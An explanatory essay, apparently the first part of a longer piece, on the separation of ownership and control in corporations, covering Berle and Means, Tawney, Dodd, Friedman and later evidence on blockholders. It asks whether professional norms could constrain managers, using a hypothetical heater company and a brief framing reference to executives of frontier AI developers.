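# Can professional norms constrain the managers of AI firms when ownership and control are separated?

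## What are the separation of ownership and control, and a professional norm?

Ownership and control are separated when the people who hold most of a firm's economic value do not decide how to run it. A pension saver with shares in a telephone company has no say over its prices, while the executive who sets them may own almost none of the company. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means gave the best-known description of this separation in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Writers on business have argued ever since about what should guide executives whom owners no longer direct. One old answer is that executives should follow the standards of a profession, as good doctors and engineers do. The question matters again for frontier AI developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because their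 executives decide when a powerful system is safe enough to sell.

### A company in miniature

Suppose Ines Marlow founds a company, Tarn Heaters, to make gas heaters for homes. The company is a separate legal person, so Tarn, not Marlow, owns the factory and owes the debts. It issues 1,000 shares, each carrying a claim on a thousandth of the profits and assets, and normally a vote. Marlow starts with all 1,000 shares, so one person holds all the claims and all the votes.

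Shareholders vote for directors rather than on products such as heaters. The directors form the board, which appoints the managers, the senior executives who run the firm day to day. Marlow's board hires Peter Lund as chief executive. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places a company's business under the board's direction and allows the holders of a majority of the voting shares to remove directors, in most cases without giving a reason. The Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* requires a yearly election of directors, and the provisions after it give each share one vote unless the company's charter sets a different rule. They also allow a shareholder to authorize someone else to vote for them, through a document called a proxy. Proxies are important for more than the convenience of shareholders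 who cannot attend the meeting.

Directors and managers owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a guide to the state's company law, care means making informed decisions, and courts step in only for gross negligence. Loyalty means putting the interests of the company and its stockholders above one's own, and it rules out breaking the law for profit. Under the "business judgment rule", a court will not second-guess a board that acted carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if the decision turned out badly. Fiduciary duty therefore protects fairly well against theft and neglect, but it gives little guidance on business decisions such as whether Tarn should make heaters or kettles.

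### What Berle and Means measured

Means, the 1932 book's junior author, produced its statistics, as Bratton (2020) notes in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*. He had set them out a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931), where he proposed that control lies with whoever has the actual power to select the board, or most of it. When American courts began to impose fiduciary duties on controlling stockholders in the late nineteenth century, they similarly looked at practical influence more than formal rights, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026).

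Means distinguished five types of control, and Tarn can pass through all of them. While Marlow owns all the shares, Tarn is under private ownership, like the Ford Motor Company, which then belonged entirely to Henry Ford and his family. If she sells 400 shares, she has majority control. She still picks the whole board, and the buyers own part of a company they cannot control.

Say she sells down to 150 shares, and nobody else holds more than a few. She may well keep control, because most small holders either ignore the election or sign whatever proxy form they are sent. This is minority control, and it depends on the managers' cooperation. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5% of the votes at the Standard Oil Company of Indiana when he asked the chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller won the board election of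 1929 with 59% of all outstanding votes, but only after an expensive public campaign, and Means doubted that a less rich and famous man could have won with such a stake.

If Marlow then sells her last shares, a thousand people own one share each. A single vote has almost no effect at the meeting, so each shareholder either stays silent or signs a proxy, which transfers the vote to a committee that the existing management has chosen. Management therefore elects the board that is supposed to supervise it, and can do so for years. Means called this management control. The closest parallel he could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope names the cardinals, who elect the next Pope.

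Marlow had another option, which Means called control through a legal device. Tarn could have issued her 100 shares with ten votes each and sold the public 900 shares with one vote each. She would then collect a tenth of the profits and cast 1,000 of the 1,900 votes. At the Cities Service Company, special stock with a par value of $1 million carried 27% of the votes, which gave it practical control of about $1 billion in assets because the other holders were scattered. Control can also be held through a pyramid of holding companies. Someone who owns just over half of a company that owns just over half of another can control the second for about a quarter of its value, and each further layer halves the investment needed. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to run eight railroads, with combined assets above $2 billion, on an investment of less than $20 million. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis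 later used the term "controlling-minority structure" for arrangements like these, in which a shareholder controls a firm while holding a small fraction of the claims on its cash flow.

Means applied his scheme to the 200 largest American non-financial companies as of the end of 1929. They comprised 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial firms, and together held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth.

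| Type of control | Who picks the board | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management control | The managers in office, through proxies | 44% | 58% |
| Legal device | Someone with most of the votes and little of the value | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control | A large holder with less than half the shares | 23% | 14% |
| Majority ownership | A holder of more than half | 5% | 2% |
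| Private ownership | An owner of nearly everything | 6% | 4% |
| In receivership | Nobody; a receiver runs the company | 1% | Negligible |

Ownership and control had separated furthest in the railroads. Managers controlled 26 of the 42 railroads, and those 26 held 79% of the group's assets. The evidence was clearest for the Pennsylvania Railroad, because a congressional committee had traced its shares past the brokers to their real owners and found that the largest holder owned about a third of one per cent of the stock.

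The leading case, though, was the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. Lipartito and Morii's *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History* calls it Berle and Means's favourite example. AT&T had about 7,000 shareholders in 1900 and well over 400,000 by the time Berle and Means's book appeared. None of them held as much as 1%, and by Means's figures the twenty largest together held 4.6%. Before the First World War, the financier Clarence Mackay had bought some 5% of the shares, four times the next largest holding, and asked for representation on the board. The company's president, Frederick Fish, refused, saying that directors must serve all the stockholders and that no particular stock interest should have its own seat. Mackay joked that by this reasoning it would be best if directors owned no stock at all, which was close to the actual situation within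 a generation.

AT&T was also unusual. Lipartito and Morii point out that many American firms of the period still had substantial family ownership. The count of 200 is also less certain than the table suggests. Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies. For the others he used newspaper reports and "street knowledge", and he admitted that many of the percentages rested on "careful guesses". Cheffins re-examined the classification in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation* and found direct evidence of dispersed shares for only 21 of the 88 companies under management control. For the rest, Berle and Means either presumed that managers were in control or traced control to another corporation that was itself controlled by its managers.

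A government committee with legal power to demand shareholder records repeated the exercise for 1939. It found no centre of ownership control in only 61 of the 200 largest companies, while families controlled 77 and other corporations controlled 56. The two counts are not quite comparable, because Means followed chains of corporate holdings to the top and would probably have classed some of those 56 companies as management-controlled. Even so, Berle and Means overstated in their 1932 book how far the change had gone, though they were right about its direction. Cheffins reports that by 1950 at least three-quarters of the chief executives and chairmen in one study of large companies owned less than 1% of the voting stock.

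### What makes a norm professional

Suppose again that Tarn has a thousand small owners. In September, Lund has a new heater ready for the winter season, when it should earn $4 million. The last round of tests shows that in a badly ventilated room a sensor occasionally sticks and carbon monoxide builds up. No regulation covers this fault, so Tarn may lawfully sell the heater, but any competent person in Lund's job would judge it unsafe from the same results. Lund puts off the launch until spring.

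Lund might do this for several reasons, which are easiest to tell apart by asking who could release him from the rule. If a statute forbade the fault, only the state could. If he were following a company policy, the board that wrote it could repeal it at its next meeting. If a retailer's purchase contract required a safety test, the retailer could waive the term or settle for money. Or perhaps Lund could not live with himself otherwise, in which case the rule is his own and the company loses it when he leaves.

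A professional norm is a standard of conduct that members of an occupation hold one another to, even when breaking it would benefit an employer or client. Tarn's board cannot waive it because the board did not make it. Lund's peers would think less of him for shipping the heater even if every shareholder thanked him, and they would expect the same restraint from his successor and his counterpart at a rival firm. The main advantage of a norm over a scrupulous individual is that it applies across firms.

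In practice, these categories overlap. Courts use professional standards to decide what counts as negligence, companies copy codes of conduct into their handbooks, and a norm probably works best on people whose conscience agrees with it. Asking who can release someone from a rule is still useful, because the answer doesn't depend on what the rule is called. A safety commitment that a company wrote and can rewrite alone is a policy, whatever its title. The definition also allows for harmful norms, since Lund's peers might be other chief executives who admire a man who meets his launch date.

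The hope that managers have norms of the better sort dates back at least to 1951, when the editors of *Fortune*, whom Lipartito and Morii quote, preferred the hired manager to the owner because "like all professional men he has a responsibility to society as a whole." They saw no conflict between this responsibility and making money, which they took as the prime measure of a company's efficiency. The heater is a harder case than they had in mind, because there the two do conflict, at least for one winter.

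Company law gives Lund room to delay but does not require him to. According to the State of Delaware's guide, directors have wide discretion over how to seek profit and are expected to consider which legal and ethical course will serve stockholders best. A board that backs Lund because a death would ruin the Tarn name would face little legal risk. A board that openly accepted a permanent loss to stockholders for the sake of strangers would have a weaker legal defense, and a professional norm would be most needed in that case. The law does not protect Lund's job in either case, and the board can dismiss him immediately.

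### The argument in four premises

The claim that professional norms can constrain managers in Lund's position, including those at AI companies, rests on four premises.

1. The separation of ownership and control gives managers discretion.
2. Professional norms can fill that discretion.
3. Something enforces the norms.
4. The enforcement survives pressure from investors and rivals.

In the first premise, managerial discretion is the range of choices a manager can make without being removed, sued or denied capital. If Marlow still had 600 shares and wanted the heater in the shops, the opinion of Lund's peers would matter little, since she could replace the board and the new board could replace him. Scattered ownership mostly removes that threat. Means recorded exceptions. In one, shareholders threw out the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, which was doing badly, after opponents accused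 them of trying to turn the customers into vegetarians. Discretion was apparently limited when a conviction, or what looked like one, coincided with poor results.

Separation does not always give power to managers. In companies controlled through a legal device, ownership and control were also separated, but power lay with people like the Van Sweringens, who could dismiss a chief executive as easily as a sole owner could. When such a person is also the chief executive, he has the most discretion, and others in his profession have very little to threaten him with. Means's figures also cover only the power to remove managers, not a firm's need for new money, although he did observe that creditors may end up in control of a company in financial trouble.

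Managers can use their discretion for large salaries and grand head offices as readily as for safety. The second premise therefore requires norms with definite content, so people in Lund's job must broadly agree on what makes a heater unsafe. The third requires a consequence for breaking those norms. A doctor who breaks the rules of medicine can lose the licence to practise, but Lund never needed a licence to run Tarn.

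The fourth premise is separate because a norm that holds in quiet years may give way when the firm comes under pressure. A competitor might launch a similar heater in October, with a similar fault, and retailers might give it the shelf space they had kept for Tarn. Tarn would then need a loan to stay in business until spring, and the bank would want a launch date before lending. Lund's thousand shareholders might still leave him alone, but the bank and the competitor can put pressure on him without their votes.

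## To whom should managers answer once owners no longer control them?

Because shareholders are scattered, Peter Lund is free to delay Tarn's heater, but he would be just as free to double his own salary. Whether that freedom is welcome depends on whom he ought to answer to. The first writers to take up that question agreed on most of the facts but disagreed on the answer.

### Tawney and the rights of owners

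The English economic historian R. H. Tawney wanted to turn industry into a profession, and he thought shareholders stood in the way. In *Industry as a Profession*, Tawney (1920) defined a profession as a trade that organizes itself, however incompletely, to perform a function. Its members follow rules meant to protect both themselves and the public. They take some responsibility for one another's competence or for the quality of what they supply, and they forbid certain kinds of conduct that would pay the individual well. Tawney acknowledged that every profession has its "blacklegs" and that some professional rules are an imposition on everybody else. He thought professions differed from business in how they measured success. A boot manufacturer who retired with half a million had succeeded even if he had made his boots out of brown paper, while an official who retired with the same sum would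 face impeachment.

Tawney thought nothing about bootmaking itself kept it from being a profession. Teaching had been a "vulgar speculation" a hundred years before he wrote, and he could imagine medicine becoming a business, with hospitals run as factories and paying dividends from treating the rich. Occupations become professions because people organize them that way, and in principle people could organize coal or shipbuilding that way too.

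Tawney argued that ownership prevents managers from acting as professionals. Managers of a joint-stock company are the salaried agents of its shareholders, so if they can raise the dividend by making the product worse, they "act strictly within their duty" in doing so. Most shareholders are connected to the business only by the return on their money, so they have no reason to prefer good service when it would lower that return. A manager with professional scruples therefore answers to owners whose one purpose conflicts with those scruples. Asking him to behave better doesn't change the owners' authority over him, so Tawney wanted to cut back their rights first.

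Tawney did not think this meant abolishing property outright. Owning capital gives a person rights to interest, profits and control, which the law can remove separately, and he would have left only the right to interest. Tarn's shareholders might get 5% a year on the money they put in, with no votes and no claim on anything above that. He listed five ways of getting there: confiscation, voluntary surrender, workers making the owners unnecessary, reducing the owners to a fixed payment, and buying them out. The choice depended on the industry. Master builders ran their own firms, and a committee of building employers and trade unionists had already proposed paying employers a salary and fixed interest and pooling the surplus. Coal owners did not run their mines. Their chief witness told the government's Coal Commission that they would not carry on the industry without complete executive control,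 and Tawney thought Parliament would have to buy them out. He was doubtful about compromises because he suspected that a director with a guaranteed minimum profit and a fixed maximum would lose the entrepreneur's motive without acquiring a public servant's.

Tawney's profession also extended beyond managers to everyone from the organizer and the scientist to the labourer, all under "rigorous public supervision". In the following chapter, *The "Vicious Circle"*, he made publishing costs and profits the first professional rule. During the war, a government costing department compared shell manufacturers' estimates with the costs in its own factories, and some prices fell by as much as half. He expected similar results if every firm had to publish its figures each quarter.

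Tawney assumed that shareholders, though passive, still appointed the people who ran the company. In the next decade, Means's work on proxies showed that in many of the largest American companies the managers in effect appointed themselves. Tawney's point could still hold, because a manager whom nobody supervises may still judge himself by the dividend. But managers might also become professionals while owners kept their legal rights, a possibility Tawney had not considered.

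### Berle's second test

Adolf Berle was a corporate lawyer who had watched managers use the loose company charters of the 1920s against their own investors. In "Corporate Powers as Powers in Trust", published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1931, he argued that managers may use their powers only for the "ratable" benefit of all the shareholders, meaning in proportion to what each one holds. *Berle's Conception of Shareholder Primacy* (Stewart, 2010) follows this argument closely. Berle applied it to the powers to issue stock, pay or withhold dividends, buy stock in other companies, amend the charter and merge. Even when a power looked absolute on paper, he wanted courts to ask first whether the managers had it and followed the formalities, and then whether they had used it fairly, by rules like those that bind a trustee to a beneficiary.

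Suppose Tarn's shares are worth $40,000 each and its charter lets the board issue new ones at any price. The board sells Lund 1,000 new shares for a dollar each. The paperwork is in order, so the sale passes the technical test. But the number of shares has doubled while the company's value has barely changed, so each old share is now worth about $20,000, and Lund has acquired half of Tarn for $1,000. The sale therefore fails Berle's second test. Berle did not apply all of trust law to managers, because he thought it too strict for people who have to run a business. His test is still in use. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster, a Delaware judge, quoted it in an October 2014 ruling, the subject of *Who Is Adolf Berle, Jr. And Why Is Vice Chancellor Laster Quoting Him?* (2014).

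All this works well against managers who enrich themselves, but Lund gains nothing by holding back the heater. Read literally, Berle's thesis would also condemn a delay that permanently cost shareholders money and benefited only strangers.

### Dodd's trustees of an institution

That consequence troubled E. Merrick Dodd, a Harvard law professor who otherwise shared Berle's distrust of managers. In *For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?* (1932), Dodd agreed that the law should stop managers from diverting profits to themselves, but denied that corporations therefore existed only to make profits for shareholders.

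Dodd started from the premise that the law permits and encourages business because it serves the community, and only secondarily because it enriches its owners. The law already required railroads to charge reasonable rates, treat all customers alike, and get a public board's consent to issue securities. The public was starting to expect more of other businesses too, especially in how they treated their workers. Dodd thought that if owners still ran their own firms, the better owners would come to share these expectations, and business might become a profession without legal compulsion. But where investors were absentee, he thought only the managers could acquire a professional spirit. He found it "hardly thinkable" that the investors, many of whom had never seen the property, would do so.

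In the last, legal step of his argument, Dodd treated the corporation as a real unit, distinct from its shareholders, and argued that managers owe their loyalty to that unit. In his view, the corporation can practise a profession like any other person in business, so its managers may spend its money as a socially responsible professional would without committing a breach of trust.

This last step is weaker than it looks, as Dodd partly saw, because managers can owe loyalty to the corporation itself and still have to maximize profit, if profit is the corporation's purpose. So he demanded clear proof that it was, and said that nobody had supplied any. The obvious place to look for proof was *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), in which a Michigan court ordered a dividend after Henry Ford had talked of sharing profits with the public through lower prices. Dodd pointed out that the court had said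 only that a business exists "primarily" for its stockholders, and that it had let Ford's expansion plans go ahead. Wells (2025) disagrees in *Changing Corporate Purpose*, arguing that courts were describing directors as trustees for stockholders by the 1830s and that *Dodge* stated what most lawyers already took for granted. Wells is probably right about the doctrine. Yet he also observes that courts rarely examine honest business decisions, and that no well-advised board admits to acting against its shareholders. Managers therefore had much of the freedom that Dodd wanted for them, as long as they didn't disclose their reasons. This is an awkward basis for a professional norm, because members of a profession have to be able to state the norm to one another.

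Dodd's best evidence that managers' attitudes were changing was a speech that Owen D. Young of General Electric gave in January 1929. Young said that managers used to be attorneys for the stockholders and were becoming trustees of an institution. He included in that institution more than 50,000 stockholders, nearly 100,000 employees, and the customers and general public. He thought capital should be safe and earn a "fair rate of return", since otherwise the company could not get any. Workers should have fair wages and steady employment, customers an honest product at a fair price, and the public a good corporate citizen. Young's view of shareholders was surprisingly close to Tawney's, since both would pay them a price for their capital rather than everything left over. But Young expected to bring this about by changing his own attitude, while Tawney wanted legislation. General Electric could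 also adopt this attitude more easily than most companies, because it financed itself from its own surplus and didn't have to persuade investors to supply capital. Dodd noted that its only outstanding bonds dated from 1902, and that since 1920 it had issued no stock except through stock dividends or splits.

Dodd was more sceptical than his use of Young suggests. He saw that executives had a selfish reason to talk this way, because if managers represent only investors, someone else, presumably the government, must protect workers and customers, and managers lose power. He also conceded that voluntary responsibility might fail, either because managers were too closely tied to profit-seeking capital or because unscrupulous competitors made restraint unworkable. Serving groups with conflicting interests might be an impossible task that gave managers "dangerous powers". Dodd asked only whether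 the law forbade them to try. Stewart records that ten years later Dodd called his own argument "rash".

### Berle's condition

Berle replied to Dodd in the same volume of the review. He conceded that Dodd's position was sound as economics and social theory, and that the heads of great companies functioned more like princes and ministers than like merchants. But company heads did not see themselves that way, their bankers recognized no social claims, and their lawyers did not advise company heads to recognize any. No mechanism existed to make them behave otherwise. Berle argued that weakening the duty to shareholders would therefore leave managers' power "for all practical purposes absolute". Managers would enforce their own claims first, and no power would pass to workers or customers. He concluded that lawyers should keep the shareholder rule until somebody could offer a "clear and reasonably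 enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else."

Suppose Lund owed a duty to Tarn's shareholders, employees, customers and the public, with no ranking among them. He could say that delaying the heater protects customers, or that shipping it protects jobs over the winter. He could close a plant for the sake of the shareholders' return, and raise his own pay because the institution needs to keep good managers. Every decision would help someone on the list, so nobody could show that he had broken the duty. Managers who have discretion but no enforceable duty are unaccountable, and calling them trustees mostly makes their power harder to criticize.

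Berle's objection gives less support to his own rule, however. A duty to shareholders forbids a manager to sell himself half the company for $1,000, but it does not stop him from lawfully selling a dangerous heater at a profit, and may encourage him to. Berle could accept this partly because he saw protecting investors as a rough way of protecting the public. He estimated that there were between five and eight million stockholders, and that adding bondholders, people with insurance policies or savings accounts, and all their families brought the total to at least half the population. Many of these people relied on the securities for sickness and old age. The argument is only as good as that estimate, and protecting investors does little for a customer who owns no shares.

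Berle required the scheme of responsibilities to be clear and enforceable, but his wording does not require the state to supply it. A profession could in principle do so if its rules were definite and its members were penalized for breaking them. Berle treated Young and his colleague Gerald Swope, General Electric's president, as exceptions, and their good intentions could not serve as such a scheme.

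### A "purely neutral technocracy"

The last chapter of *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, published the same year, seems at first to contradict Berle's position. Berle and Means argued there that shareholders, by giving up control and responsibility, had weakened their claim to have the company run for them alone. The managers who had taken control had no better claim, and the community's interests came before those of both groups. Berle and Means ended by suggesting that the people in control of great corporations might develop into a "purely neutral technocracy", which would balance the claims of different groups and give each a share of the income according to public policy. They called this development "almost essential if the corporate system is to survive", in the same sentence, which The New York Review of Books quotes in full in a review of one of Berle's later books.

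The chapter and the reply to Dodd are consistent because both assume the same order of events. In the chapter, strict enforcement of shareholders' rights is a temporary protection against plunder by managers. Those rights should give way once someone has worked out a "convincing system of community obligations" and people generally accept it. The reply tells lawyers what to do until then. Neither text describes the obligations, and the book does not explain who would choose the technocrats or what would keep them neutral. This is a large gap in the theory, since the book had just shown that managers choose themselves.

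Berle's politics at the time suggest that he expected government to fill it. In 1932 he was advising Franklin Roosevelt's presidential campaign, and he drafted a speech that called on industrial groups to cooperate for the public good and on government to make them do so if they refused. Bratton and Wachter (2008), in *Shareholder Primacy's Corporatist Origins*, call this corporatism, in which government consults the main groups in society, defines a public interest with them, and expects corporations to adapt to it even at their shareholders' expense. Cioffi, in *Fiduciaries, Federalization, and Finance Capitalism*, more cautiously calls it "quasi-corporatist". On either description, Berle's technocrats would have answered to public policy rather than governed themselves as a profession.

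Many corporate lawyers nevertheless remember Berle as the grandfather of shareholder primacy, the doctrine that managers should run companies for shareholders alone. *From Pluralism to Individualism* (Tsuk, 2005) attributes this to a change in how scholars read Berle and Means's book, which was about corporate power and its rivalry with the state. From the 1960s on, and especially by the 1980s, scholars who trusted markets read it as a book about what the separation of ownership and control costs investors. Stewart gives much of the credit to the legal scholar Henry Manne, who used Berle's emphasis on shareholders to defend economic efficiency, though Berle objected in print.

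Berle's early writing does not look like that of a simple defender of shareholders. In a 1921 article, "How Labor Could Control", he proposed that unions buy companies and distribute the shares among the staff, from the chairman down to the loomfixers. His 1931 article on powers in trust contains most of a chapter of the later book but omits a passage in which he admits that courts might one day stop treating large companies as private property. Stewart concludes that Berle always saw shareholder primacy as an interim measure. This conclusion rests heavily on diaries and biography, and no document explains why Berle left the passage out. Bratton and Wachter think that he did believe in shareholder primacy and later became a New Deal corporatist. The disagreement is about what he thought in 1931; by the time he replied to Dodd, he had put the condition in writing.

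### What Berle conceded in 1954

Two decades later, in *The 20th Century Capitalist Revolution*, Berle wrote that the argument had been settled "squarely in favor of Professor Dodd's contention". According to The New York Review of Books, he was describing practice, since managers now said that they considered interests beyond the shareholders', though people sometimes treat his remark as a surrender. The law had changed much less. It let companies give money to good causes, but it still described legal duty mainly in terms of shareholders' interests. Even in the leading case on corporate giving, *A.P. Smith v. Barlow*, the New Jersey court that allowed the donation, as Wells notes, emphasized the company's own long-term benefit and was careful to limit the amount. In a 1959 foreword, Berle accepted that events had gone Dodd's way but added that he was not convinced this was right.

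Berle had still not found the enforceable scheme he wanted. In his 1954 book, he wrote that the only real control over the great corporations was the tacit philosophy of the people who ran them. That philosophy is close to a professional norm, but it has no agreed content and no penalty for violations, and in 1932 Berle had refused to rely on it.

### The responsible corporation and its critics

By the 1950s the view that Dodd had put forward tentatively was close to orthodoxy. Clarence Francis, the president of General Foods, told Congress in 1949 that he had a "three-way responsibility" to consumers, to his associates in the business and to 68,000 stockholders, according to Temple Law's *The Purpose of a Corporation*. The Harvard economist Carl Kaysen gave the idea its best-known academic statement in 1957. He wrote that management saw itself as responsible to stockholders, employees, customers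 and the general public, and perhaps above all to "the firm itself as an institution". He called the result the "soulful corporation". Wells is rightly careful about how much to infer from such accounts of how managers saw themselves, since mid-century companies may have treated workers well because unions and government were strong enough to insist on it.

Kaysen's colleague Edward Mason criticised the theory of the responsible manager in "The Apologetics of 'Managerialism'" (1958, cited in Nodoushani and Nodoushani, *The Debate on Corporate Governance*, 1999). He argued that classical economists could explain why a greedy mill owner served the public, since a competitor would take his customers if he charged too much. Those who defended big business by appealing to responsible managers had no comparable mechanism. They could not show what standard a manager used to weigh wages against prices,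 or why the outcome should be good. A year later Mason asked who had chosen these men to exercise such authority, and answered that "they selected themselves". Berle had raised the same objection, but Mason was addressing people who thought the problem had gone away.

Milton Friedman made the most famous attack in a 1970 newspaper essay, "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits". He argued that an executive is an employee of the shareholders, and that one who spends company money on an unprofitable social aim is spending other people's money, in effect levying a tax and deciding how to use the proceeds. Suppose Lund's delay costs Tarn $4 million. Shareholders might bear the loss, at $4,000 a share, or Lund could pass it on to customers by charging more for kettles or to workers by cutting wages. In each case, he chooses the cause and who pays for it. Unlike legislators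 who tax and spend, he answers to Tarn's board and not to voters.

The charge is strongest against corporate charity, and Dodd had in a way anticipated it. He pointed out that a town that does not fund poor relief through donations may have to fund it through taxes, which companies pay anyway, so many people saw a corporate gift as a fair share of a common burden. His example was the New York Telephone Company, which gave $233,000 to charity in three years, $130,000 of it for unemployment relief. The state regulator ruled that the gifts had to come out of surplus and not operating expenses, which in practice meant that shareholders paid for them instead of telephone customers. In that case a public body decided who would pay, whereas Friedman objects to cases in which the executive alone decides.

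One reply is that shareholders consent to directors' wide discretion, since they know about it when they buy shares. A company can also write a social purpose into its charter, as benefit corporations now do. The consent argument is stronger for investors who buy after the purpose is public than for those who already held shares, because a shareholder who sells in protest gets a price that reflects the loss. It does not cover customers and employees, who have not consented.

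A better reply is that Tarn was not entitled to all of the $4 million. Taxation takes something that people own, and some of this money exists only because Tarn would be putting carbon monoxide into the bedrooms of customers who do not know about the sensor. If Lund gives that money up, he is declining to profit by endangering them, which is hard to describe as spending the shareholders' money on a cause of his own. Friedman accepted part of this. He thought an executive should make as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom", and without deception. If the heads of heater companies do hold one another to a rule against selling known defects, the rule looks like ethical custom, and Lund would have to obey it by Friedman's own standard. But Friedman would not have extended the point very far. He counted it as taxation when an executive cuts pollution by more than the law or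 the company's own interest requires, although pollution also harms people who never agreed to it.

The reply therefore works best for a definite rule about harm from the company's own product, and gets weaker as the aim becomes broader. It also favours professional norms over private conscience, because an executive who follows his profession's rule has much less choice of cause than one who follows his conscience. Still, nobody outside the profession elected the people who made the rule, and they may have made it for their own convenience. Tawney warned of this and wanted public supervision for that reason.

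Friedman also had a practical objection, which is in tension with his objection about taxes. He doubted that a socially minded executive would keep his job. The shareholders would dismiss him, or the share price would fall until someone bought the company and dismissed him. If that is true, managers have little power to tax anyone and little room to follow professional norms.

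## Did separation free managers from profit pressure?

Friedman doubted that a socially minded executive would keep his job, which challenges the first premise, that the separation of ownership and control gives managers discretion. The premise could be false at Tarn even if the company had a thousand registered shareholders. Sixty of the shares might belong to Marlow's cousins, who vote together and have a seat on the board. Or ownership might be scattered, but a takeover bidder, a lender or Lund's own pay could still push him towards the decisions an owner would have made. Critics of Berle and Means have made both arguments.

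### How scattered were the owners?

In 1974 the sociologist Maurice Zeitlin objected, as Cheffins later did, that Berle and Means had often presumed management control because they could find no large owner. Such an owner could still exist, since a family can spread its shares among many relatives. Mizruchi (2004), in *Berle and Means revisited*, reports that by Zeitlin's count managers clearly controlled no more than 23% of the 200 companies. Zeitlin and a colleague later traced kinship ties among shareholders in Chile, which showed who was in control more accurately than the usual percentage test did.

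By 1974, newer evidence supported Berle and Means. The economist Robert Larner had repeated their exercise for 1963, lowering the threshold for control from 20% to 10%, and found no controlling owner in 169 of the 200 largest companies. Zeitlin disputed this too. Using a *Fortune* article and reexamining Larner's data, he classified at least 40% of Larner's companies as owner-controlled. Drawing on Philip Burch, who had searched the business press for signs of family influence, he said the figure could be 60% or more. He suggested that the separation of ownership and control might be a "pseudofact".

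The 60% figure is weaker than it sounds, partly because it combines two groups. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) reports that Burch classed 43% of the 300 largest industrial companies as "probably" under family control and another 16% as "possibly" so. For the "possibly" group, Burch had only hints of control, such as a relative on the board. He also counted a company as family-controlled if the family had just a 5% stake and a board seat. With 60 of Tarn's 1,000 shares and a cousin on the board, Marlow's family would have control by Burch's test but not by Larner's. Cheffins and Bank found that nearly all the sceptical studies of the period used a 5% test. They think a 10% test would probably have made management control the more common result, though they admit this is speculation. Zeitlin established that the evidence was thinner than most social scientists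 assumed, but not that hidden families ran most large companies.

A later challenge used better data. Holderness (2009), in *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States*, studied a representative random sample of 375 American public companies from 1995 and found that 96% had at least one "blockholder", a shareholder with 5% or more. Together the blockholders owned 39% of the stock on average, and where a company had a blockholder, the largest block averaged 26%. According to VoxEU's *The role of blockholders in governance*, even a firm with a million shareholders may have strong oversight if one of them owns enough to make watching the managers worthwhile.

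But the average company in Holderness's sample was worth $1.1 billion, and Berle and Means were writing about very large companies. Cheffins and Bank cite a study of 4,202 companies in which directors and officers owned 21% of the shares on average, but only 1.5% in the largest 420. Another study found that 86% of the 500 largest companies had no shareholder with 20% or more. Size doesn't explain the whole difference, because other broad samples contained many more companies without a blockholder than Holderness's did. Still, the separation that Berle and Means described seems to occur mainly in very large companies.

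Diamond, in *The 'Corporate Governance' Myth*, rejects the idea of separation. He argues that large investors, directors and share-owning executives belong to one class and run companies together for profit. He points to founders such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, who kept control through special voting shares, a device that some AI developers also use. He also discusses companies that tried to put other goals ahead of profit. The founders of craigslist openly declined to maximize their company's value, and eBay, a minority shareholder, took them to court. The judge held that directors who choose a for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, went public in 2015 with a certificate of social responsibility. Two years later it ran into financial trouble, dropped the certificate, dismissed its chief executive and laid off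 8% of its staff, and its share price soon recovered. Two cases cannot show that managers in general lack room to act, but in both, managers faced pressure for profit without a majority owner demanding it.

### What the large funds do with their votes

Pension funds, mutual funds and insurers have since replaced the small shareholders Berle and Means described. Households owned 46% of American corporate shares in 2000 and 36% in 2008. In 2016, the five largest institutional investors held an average of 21% of the shares in each of the 20 largest companies without a controlling owner, and the largest 50 held 44%. The law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon consider the Berle and Means description out of date because the representatives of institutions with effective control of many large companies could fit around a boardroom table.

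Cheffins thinks it is too early to say that the separation of ownership and control has ended, because these investors seldom act like owners. An index fund, which holds shares to match the market as cheaply as possible, has little reason to spend money on improving one company, because its fees would rise while rival funds holding the same shares would get the same benefit for free. When Cheffins wrote in 2018, BlackRock had about 35 people to oversee its holdings in 14,000 companies, and State Street had about a dozen for 9,000. In 2017, BlackRock voted with management 91% of the time and Vanguard 94%. Activist hedge funds, which buy a stake in order to demand changes, do challenge managers, but only 5% of their most aggressive campaigns in 2016 targeted companies worth more than $10 billion. Jeffrey Immelt ran General Electric for 16 years, though its share price never exceeded its level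 in the year he took over.

A count of open fights probably understates the pressure, because boards also respond to attacks that may never come. Cheffins also reports that boards have learned to "think like an activist", holding drills to find the weaknesses a hedge fund would attack and correcting them in advance. The large funds rarely start a campaign, but they often support a credible one. If funds like these owned Tarn, Lund could delay one heater without hearing from them. If he accepted low returns for years, somebody would probably offer the funds a plan to replace him, and they might well vote for it.

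### Did manager-run firms earn less?

If separation freed managers from pressure for profit, companies that managers controlled should have earned less than companies with a dominant owner. Their managers might also be expected to pay themselves more. In *The Literature of Economics* (1983), the Chicago economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland examined the figures available to Berle and Means's contemporaries and found no reliable sign of either effect.

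Economists had run similar tests on post-war companies. Of the studies that Mizruchi reviews, two found slightly higher profits under owner control, a third found no effect, and Larner's, the most comprehensive, found a negligible difference. David James and Michael Soref studied dismissals of chief executives among the 500 largest American manufacturers in 1965. The best predictor of a dismissal was a fall in profits the year before. Whether an owner or the managers controlled the company made no significant difference.

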